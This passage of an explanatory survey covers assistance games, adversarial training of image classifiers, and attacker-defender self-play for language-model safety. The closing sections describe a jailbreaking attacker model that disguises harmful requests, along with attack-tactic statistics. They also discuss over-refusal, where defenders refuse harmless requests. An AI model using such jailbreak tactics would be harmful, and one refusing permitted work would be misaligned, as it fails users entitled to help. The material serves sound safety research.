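The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can compute the result of each move from the rules, but an assistant does not know what the human will do next or which blocks will earn a reward. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. The search uses the action prediction to simulate the human and the block probabilities to average the reward over possible goals. Training then moves the policy towards the actions selected by the search.

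The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human trained to imitate people. In the table, human actions are the blocks that the human placed or broke.

| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Share of goal built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
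| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no real difference (80.2% and 158 actions), so the gain does not come from extra computation during play. In a smaller test, a version of the network without memory gave no useful help.

After a practice round, sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a fine-tuned assistant, and with an expert human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a person broke one or two wrong ones.

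Laidlaw and colleagues built the fine-tuned assistant to resemble the early stages of chatbot training. It first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions in 10,000 episodes, and then to imitate a human helper in only nine recorded sessions. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single step left or up was helpful. Their study is good evidence that assistance games can produce a useful assistant for real people, but weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the methods companies use to train chatbots.

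### Goals that one action can reveal

AssistanceZero needs heavy computation because its uncertainty about the goal can last for the whole game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a single human action can remove this uncertainty. In the paper's example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one more to place. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

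A literal robot assumes that the human picks at random among the moves that would be equally good for someone building alone. Such a person always places the first block at the side when building the wide shape, and does so half the time when building the tall one. If the robot initially gives the wide shape probability *b*, a block at the side raises this to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, so the robot completes the tall shape. A block on top would only make the tall shape seem more likely. A human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes the human to be.

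Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add two steps of reasoning. First, the human anticipates a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If this human wants the tall shape, starting on top is slightly better because it leaves the robot less doubt about what to do next. If the human wants the wide shape, starting at the side is better. Second, a pragmatic robot expects such a human and can therefore infer the intended shape from the first move. The human loses nothing by signalling this way, since both moves are equally good starts for the tall shape.

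They call a game action-separable if this reasoning gives every goal its own signal and signalling never reduces the players' reward. They prove that the two players then get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better, so this is an optimal equilibrium of the whole game, and the time to compute it grows only linearly with the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. But each goal needs at least one human action of its own, which is impossible in the Minecraft game, with its 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals. The proof also assumes that the players are rational enough to act on even a tiny advantage.

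Earlier critics had worried that pragmatic robots depend too much on whether people really do teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such robots respond more to human actions, and so give people more control, even if the model is inaccurate. Their own example gives mixed support. If the wide shape has a prior probability of 0.2, the pair builds the wrong shape this often:

| Robot | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
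|---|---|---|
| Literal | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic | 40% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot works perfectly for someone who knows the convention. Someone who wants the tall shape but does not know the convention will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wide shape.

### When the model of the human is wrong

Every assistance method has this dependence on a model of the human. The usual choice is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which

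$$\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta) \;\propto\; e^{\beta\, Q^*(s,a;\theta)}.$$

*Q*\* is the total reward the human can expect after taking action *a* and acting optimally from then on. If β is 0, the human acts at random, and as β grows, the human approaches perfect rationality (the reverse of how β worked in the off-switch game). When one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, a human with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. RLHF commonly uses the same formula to turn people's comparisons into a reward.

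Real people differ from this model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives exact conditions for which differences matter when the learner has unlimited data. If the learner assumes the Boltzmann model, the learned reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the real person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. If the learned reward must also rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the value of β. A model that assumes perfect rationality is not robust to any error, and none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the world.

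These conditions demand exactly the right optimal policies or ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that a nearly correct model may not give even a nearly correct reward. It used a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically. Even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a distance of 0.5 or more, at which point the learned reward is almost unrelated to the real one. This happens because a reward can contain large terms that cancel out over time and so leave behaviour unchanged. At a slightly different discount rate they no longer cancel, and what remains can outweigh the actual goal.

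Small errors about behaviour can do similar damage. Under the Boltzmann model, two people with faint and opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a robot that slightly misreads one person's behaviour can infer the opposite preferences. The distance measure overstates the harm in this example because it ignores the strength of preferences, and people with faint preferences lose little when a robot gets them wrong. These are also worst cases, and Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible rewards might exclude some of them. But the limited set would still have to include the true reward, which is hard to ensure.

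The roboticist Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the original assistance-game paper, was more hopeful in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment* (2023). Dragan did call the noisily rational model "completely wrong", though sometimes useful, and said that a tiny error in just the wrong place can have a catastrophic effect on the learned reward. But *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), which contains the theory behind the talk, also proves that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model if behaviour is log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this condition means that one reward fits the data best and other rewards fit steadily worse the further they are from it. Dragan said this "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that nobody has shown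 when it holds. They add that the proof measures the plain numerical difference between rewards, which can be tiny even for two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders.

Experiments suggest that common human habits are enough to mislead a robot about what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted walker who heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the nearby reward is worth about as much. The Boltzmann model isn't safe for this walker, who usually fails to take the best action. Across the simulations, using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality did. Irrationality sometimes even helped when the robot knew which kind it was dealing with. People can also seem to prefer something when they had no alternative. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward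 Inference*, by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had.

The main reply is that better human models can be learned from data. Dragan admitted making only a little progress in years of work on human models, but hoped that what large AI models have learned about human behaviour would help. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in Minecraft. Two that simply pursued the reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, when real people finished 80%. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and search came close on both measures, and assistants trained with models of this kind generally did best when paired with other simulated humans. The data came from only five people in 18 sessions.

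This is progress, but the experimenters had assigned the goals themselves, so they could observe how people act when they want a particular house. Ordinary assistants lack this advantage. Outside the laboratory nobody records the true goal, and the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and habits. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to tell these combinations apart.

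### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work but described how the method could apply to them. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions, whereas RLHF usually rewards single replies. It would also gain nothing by fooling the user unless it fooled the judge too.

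By late 2026 researchers had applied the method to language models, though only in small experiments. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, defines a "conversational assistance game", fixes a model of the user and treats the assistant's task as a POMDP. In tests, a different model plays the user, so the assistant cannot rely on having a perfect model of the user.

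Other work has the same structure but does not always call it an assistance game. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant can ask a question, give one answer, or give several answers for different readings of the request. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model with a simulated user who knows the hidden intent, and rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate model assigns to the correct answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with a patient simulated user and another with an impatient one.

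*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test of the human model. It compares copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. The simulator and the judges saw the user's intent, but the assistant did not. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a language model prompted to play a user did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. On a benchmark of real requests, a larger simulator produced a better assistant when it was fine-tuned but not when it was role-playing, so a more capable language model is not automatically a better model of people. The gains were largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing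 and negligible in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on working out what the user wants.

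## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Someone who trains an image classifier and someone who tries to fool it have opposite aims, so researchers usually model their contest as a zero-sum game. In an assistance game, by contrast, the human and the robot share a payoff.

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values, scores each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. It labelled 88% of unaltered test images correctly and none of the altered ones.

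A linear classifier shows how such small changes can have a large effect. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and the attacker may change each number by 8/255, about 3% of its range. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, all the changes add together and shift the total by 0.96.

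### The min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trace it back to Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the image, which can alter each pixel value by at most ε. The loss *L* is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The defender commits to θ first. The attacker then sees θ and picks the change that maximises the loss for each image separately. This is a zero-sum Stackelberg game, and the ambiguity set is the small box of allowed changes around each image.

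If the defender finds weights that make this worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed change to a typical image will fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee covers only changes within the box. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could slightly exceed that limit. The box also cannot be arbitrarily large, because with ε above 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

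### The training loop

Adversarial training tries to solve both halves of the problem with gradients:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images and shift each one by a random amount within the box.
2. Compute how the loss would change with each number in the image, move every number one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any number that has left the box.
3. Repeat the second step several times. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255.
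4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

The attack in steps 2 and 3 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, at an exact worst case, the gradient of the loss also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, because the networks' loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate worst cases.

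Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached many different local maxima, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. On CIFAR-10 their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack. On MNIST the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%.

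Under adversarial training, small networks learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Networks trained against an attack that took only one large step learned to resist that attack but not PGD.

PGD can miss the most damaging change to an image, so a network's accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

### No equilibrium without randomness

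Pinot and colleagues asked whether the game has a Nash equilibrium when both sides are deterministic, meaning that the defender uses one classifier and the attacker moves each image to one fixed place. An uninteresting equilibrium can exist if attacks carry no penalty. With two classes that have bell-shaped distributions on a line, for example, the attacker pushes every point as far as possible towards the boundary between them, and the defender gains nothing by moving the boundary.

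They then penalised the attacker slightly, either for each image altered or for the size of the change, and proved that no deterministic equilibrium remains. If a classifier separates cats from dogs, the attacker's best reply is to move the cats nearest the boundary across it and leave all other images alone, since altering them would incur a penalty and gain nothing. The strip on the cat side of the boundary now contains no cats and only the occasional dog, so the defender's best reply is to label that strip "dog". But the classifier would then get the cats from that strip wrong without any attack, so the attacker would incur a penalty for moving them and gain nothing. For any pair of deterministic policies, at least one side can do better by changing its own.

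Pinot and colleagues correctly conclude that adversarial training will never be a perfect defence, because a new best attack always appears after training. Their theorem does not establish how much harm the new attack does. The defender moves first in the min-max problem, and whichever classifier it picks has a worst-case loss, whether or not an equilibrium exists. The theorem does imply that an attacker who knows the classifier does strictly better than one who must choose an attack in advance. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fits this pattern. It classified 50.0% of images correctly under a seven-step attack computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when they computed the attack on a separately trained copy.

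### Mixing classifiers

Randomising restores the equilibrium here, as it does in matching pennies. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of the data is at 0 and is labelled "minus". A quarter is at −1 and a quarter at +1, both labelled "plus". The attacker can move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. The first labels a point "plus" only if it is to the left of −½, and the second only if it is to the right of +½.

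Each classifier alone misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack. The attacker beats the first classifier by moving the minus points to −1 and the plus point at −1 to 0, since the classifier already gets the other plus point wrong. If the defender instead picks one of the two classifiers at random for each input, moving a minus point to −1 fools only the first and moving it to +1 fools only the second, so either attack works half the time. The attacker can still get every plus point misclassified, so the error rate under attack is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

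If the attacker always moved the minus points to +1, the defender could switch to the first classifier for good and cut the error to ½. So the attacker should toss a coin too, and then neither side can gain by changing alone. (This assumes that the defender has only these two classifiers. A rule that always answered "plus" would be wrong just half the time.)

Meunier and colleagues prove that moving second gives neither player an advantage in the general game if both may randomise, under mild conditions, chiefly that the loss is bounded. A neural network's loss lacks the curvature that the minimax theorem requires, but the proof works because the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist, and they bring the defender as close as one likes to its best possible result. Exact equilibria exist if the defender mixes a finite list of classifiers.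 The defender's mixture limits the average error against every allowed attack, provided that the attacker cannot see which classifier the defender has drawn.

Finding a good mixture is hard because computing the attacker's exact best reply is usually intractable (NP-hard). With mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues improved on ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point. Training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

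### A gain that did not survive

Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger gain. They proved that any single classifier does better in the worst case when mixed, in some proportion, with a second one that is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first. Following this proof, they trained one network adversarially, generated attacks against it, trained a second network on the attacked images, and then used the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, this mixture reached an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone, and lost only 0.03 on unaltered images.

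This gain disappeared under a better attack. Pinot and colleagues had adapted PGD to the mixture by having it raise the average loss of the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that such an attack can fail even when a successful one is easy to find. For example, suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries at right angles, each 0.8 away from the image, and an attacker can move the image a distance of 1 in any direction. Moving the image straight towards either boundary takes it across and fools the mixture half the time. The averaged attack moves the image between the two directions, so it gets only 0.71 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier.

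Their own attack targets the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change if it does not raise the mixture's accuracy. They proved that, for linear classifiers, the attack always finds a successful change if one exists and all the classifiers start out correct. They then retrained mixtures by Pinot's recipe. With ResNet-20, a small network, the mixture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.1% under the averaged attack and 40.7% under the new one, while a single adversarially trained network scored 45.7% under PGD. The mixture was also less accurate than the single network with four other network designs and on three other image sets. The mixture did best when it used the first network every time.

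The theorem still holds, because it concerns exact best replies, which the recipe only approximates. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a mixture to help. The smaller gain that Meunier and colleagues found is also somewhat doubtful, because they too measured it with a version of PGD adapted to mixtures.

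### When taking turns never settles

Even where a robust deterministic equilibrium exists, two players who keep responding to each other's last move may never reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. Each feature, or number in the input, has an average of μ for one label and −μ for the other, and the attacker can change it by up to ε. The paper calls a feature non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then remove or reverse the feature's connection with the label.

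In a simulation by Balcan and colleagues, each of 2,000 non-robust features had an average of μ = 0.01 for the label +1, and the attacker could shift a feature by at most 0.02. If the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by 0.02 against the label, which changes its average for the label +1 to −0.01. A classifier retrained on these data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker's best response is then to shift the original feature the other way, to an average of 0.03, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again. The same cycle occurs in matching pennies when each player responds to the other's last move. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the training objective penalises large weights strongly enough.

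At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by exactly 0.01, half the allowed amount, so that the feature's average is zero for both labels. The defender then gives the feature a weight of zero, so changes to it no longer affect the classifier's output. Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. This does not contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues, because the game here does not penalise attacks. If it penalised pointless changes even slightly, the attacker would stop making them and the defender would start using the feature again.

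The defender can reach this classifier by anticipating the attacker's reply instead of answering the last attack. For a linear classifier with weights *w* the worst change is known exactly, and substituting it into the training objective gives

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Each unit of weight on a non-robust feature earns 0.01 on average and costs 0.02, so the best weight is zero.

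In the simulation, the classifier trained by taking turns classified every unaltered input correctly and misclassified every attacked one. The classifier trained by anticipating the attack was right 70% of the time in both cases, which is how often the one robust feature matched the label. On a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, after ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with the first method and 80% with the second.

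How far this applies to ordinary adversarial training is less clear, because the proof assumes that each side finds its best reply before the other moves. When Balcan and colleagues took only one gradient step on the classifier between attacks, the two methods performed about equally well on the digits. With a second step, the accuracy of the alternating method fell by 10 points. The training loop that Mądry and colleagues used takes one step per batch, so it is closer to the case where the two methods performed about equally well.

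### An attacker with the wrong objective

The second gap between theory and practice is that, in training, the attacker maximises a smooth surrogate for the classification error that the defender cares about. The error is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it is flat except where it jumps between these values, and its gradient gives no guidance. The surrogate is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

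Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that replacing the classification error with a surrogate loss is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. A suitable surrogate is never smaller than the error, so a defender who makes it small also makes the error small. But an attacker who makes it large may leave the error at zero. In a version of their example with ten classes, the attacker can change an image in two ways. Change A gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and each of the other eight 0.10. Change B gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. An attacker maximising cross-entropy, a common surrogate, would choose A, which leaves the image correctly classified, even though B would cause an error.

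| Change | Correct label | Likeliest wrong label | Cross-entropy | Margin | Network fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.01 | No |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.02 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy may choose a change that leaves the image correctly classified, even when another change would have caused an error. This problem can get worse as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, a change that leaves the correct label barely ahead, at a probability of 0.0011, has a cross-entropy of 6.8. The defender then trains on images that cause no error and learns nothing about those that do, so a low training loss no longer guarantees much about error under attack.

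Robey and colleagues' repair is to give the two players different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, and the defender still minimises the cross-entropy ℓ:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \max_{j\neq y}\,\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

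The margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so an attacker who finds the largest margin within the box finds an adversarial example if one exists. Since the margin changes smoothly, the attacker can use gradients to increase it. In practice, the algorithm, called BETA, runs one attack for each wrong label and keeps the most successful one. Because the attacker and the defender optimise different objectives, the game is no longer zero-sum.

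BETA worked very well as an attack. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, the usual standard, which is a much more elaborate combination of four attacks. BETA's benefit for training networks was narrower. The table gives percentages for networks of the same design, tested with APGD, a refined form of PGD. The best version is the one that did best on separate validation images during training, and the last version is the one at the end of training.

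| Trained against | Unaltered images, best version | Under attack, best version | Under attack, last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Standard adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then declines. Against plain ten-step PGD, it fell from 46.7% to 39.9%. BETA almost eliminates this decline, which supports the view that the surrogate loss was partly responsible for it. But developers can already avoid most of the decline by stopping training early, and the best checkpoints from the two methods differ by only about one percentage point. The surrogate loss therefore does not explain why these networks still failed on more than half of the attacked images. BETA also does not restore a full guarantee,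 because a neural network's margin has many local maxima and a gradient search can miss the highest.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The usual leaderboard is RobustBench, which tests networks with AutoAttack. Its top CIFAR-10 entry for changes of up to 8/255 is a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. For ordinary networks, the table uses the reference accuracies in *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

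| Image set | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Top robust network, unaltered images | Top robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 75.2% | 42.7% |

Progress since the 45.8% of 2017 is somewhat larger than the figures suggest, because AutoAttack is stronger than the PGD attack used for the older figure. But an attacker can still fool the best network on about a quarter of the images in a set that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* found a substantial loss even when it compared them with ordinary networks of the same design.

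These robustness scores are upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. The second-ranked entry on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but only 73.1% under an attack tailored to its defence. Some methods avoid this problem by proving a guarantee. Randomised smoothing, for instance, adds random noise to the input and guarantees robustness to changes up to a certain overall size, measured by straight-line distance rather than separately for each input value.

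## Attacker and defender language models trained against each other

Someone attacking a language model can send any text, whereas the attacker in the image games could change each pixel only slightly. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives help its safety training taught it to refuse. Developers usually collect jailbreaks, train the model to resist them, and then look for new ones. Some researchers have replaced this cycle with a game in which an attacking model and a defending model learn at the same time.

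The defender can fail by giving harmful help or by refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Researchers call the second failure over-refusal. A defender that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the payoffs have to penalise both failures.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both sides. (Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.) Training repeats five steps:

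1. Draw requests from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged.
2. Have the model, as attacker, rewrite the rest. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent and a harmless one look suspicious. It first writes out private reasoning, which the defender never sees.
3. Have the same model, as defender, reason privately and answer.
4. Ask a judge, a classifier called WildGuard, whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
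5. Turn these labels into rewards and adjust the model's weights so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. As in RLHF, a penalty holds the model near its starting point.

The attacker and defender share the same weights but receive opposite rewards, so the algorithm compares each output only with others from the same role. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical.

The defender's reward has two parts, one for giving a harmless answer and one for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. If each part is worth 1 point, the payoffs are:

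| Judge's label for the request | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Two additional rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles receive a small reward for using the right format, and the attacker receives a bonus if its rewrite keeps a harmful request harmful or a harmless request harmless.

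The attacks stay varied mainly because the defender keeps changing. Once it resists a tactic, that tactic stops earning the attacker a reward. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86% of attacks used the same tactic, surrounding the request with a detailed context. In self-play, the most common tactic made up 30% of attacks. Even so, five tactics accounted for 99% of the self-play attacks. The attacks were even less varied without private reasoning.

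### The equilibrium theorem

The theorem concerns a simplified game. The judge gives each request *x* and answer *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), which is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender maximises the expected score and the attacker minimises it. Theorem 1 states that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, then for every request *x*

$$r\big(x,\, \pi_D^*(x)\big) \ge 0 .$$

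So the defender answers safely whatever the attacker asks, as measured by the judge. This includes requests that the equilibrium attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender answered some request *x*₀ unsafely. An attacker who always sent *x*₀ would reduce the expected score to −1. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so the score must already be −1. But a defender who refused everything would score at least 0, so the defender could gain by switching, which contradicts equilibrium.

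This argument assumes that the payoffs are exactly opposed, that the attacker can send any request, that the defender can always refuse without scoring below 0, and that play has reached an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues do not claim that training reaches one.

The proof treats the defender's answer to each request as fixed, although language models usually sample their answers. With random answers, the proof shows only that the average score for each request is at least 0. A defender that answered *x*₀ helpfully half the time, for +1, and unsafely half the time, for −1, would meet this condition. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the defender is useful. If refusal is the best possible answer to some request, an attacker that always sends that request and a defender that refuses everything are in equilibrium.

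The rewards used in training fit the theorem only loosely. In the table above, a harmful answer to a request labelled harmless earns 0, so a score of at least 0 does not imply safety. It would do so only if the harm part weighed more than the refusal part. Liu and colleagues treat the extra terms as constraints on the two policies and write that the theorem then applies "verbatim". That seems too strong, because their constraints require that the attacker remain able to produce harmless requests and that the defender not refuse them, which appears to exclude both policies the proof relies on.

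### Attacks before and after training

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The table gives percentages for three of the five, before and after training. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of ready-made attacks. AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

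| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 67.5 → 21.4 |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 |
| Harmless requests resembling attacks that the model answered | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 33.4 → 34.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| IFEval | 74.3 → 68.4 | 80.4 → 74.3 | 77.3 → 69.3 |

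Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. The models improved substantially but remained easy to attack.

Models trained with Self-RedTeam also became more resistant to some attacks that were not used in training. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model revises its request after each failure, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% against the 14-billion-parameter model. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell less, from 76% to 66%, possibly because Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges.

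Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of attacks, which helps show how much of the improvement comes from the game. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 50.5% with fixed attacks and 37.2% with self-play. On HarmBench it was 8.4% with fixed attacks and 6.4% with self-play, though training on fixed attacks gave slightly better results on that benchmark for the two smaller models in the table. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples, so part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

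Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 30,000 of its own answers to harmless requests, which limited the loss of usefulness from the game. Without this step, the 14-billion-parameter model was safer, with 27.2% attack success on WildJailbreak, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 21.0%. When Llama was trained with neither the fine-tuning nor the private reasoning, only 2.4% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, but the model answered just 52.8% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. Attack success is therefore hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate.

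### Payoffs that are not opposed

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker's goal should not be the exact opposite of the defender's. Gibberish is a bad answer to any request, so in a zero-sum game an attacker could win by making the defender produce it. In their system, AdvGame, the attacker is trained to make the defender help with harmful requests and evade harmless ones, while the defender is trained to evade harmful requests and help with harmless ones, so neither benefits from gibberish. The objection applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam, whose defender loses no reward for answering a harmless request with gibberish, provided the judge does not mistake it for a refusal.

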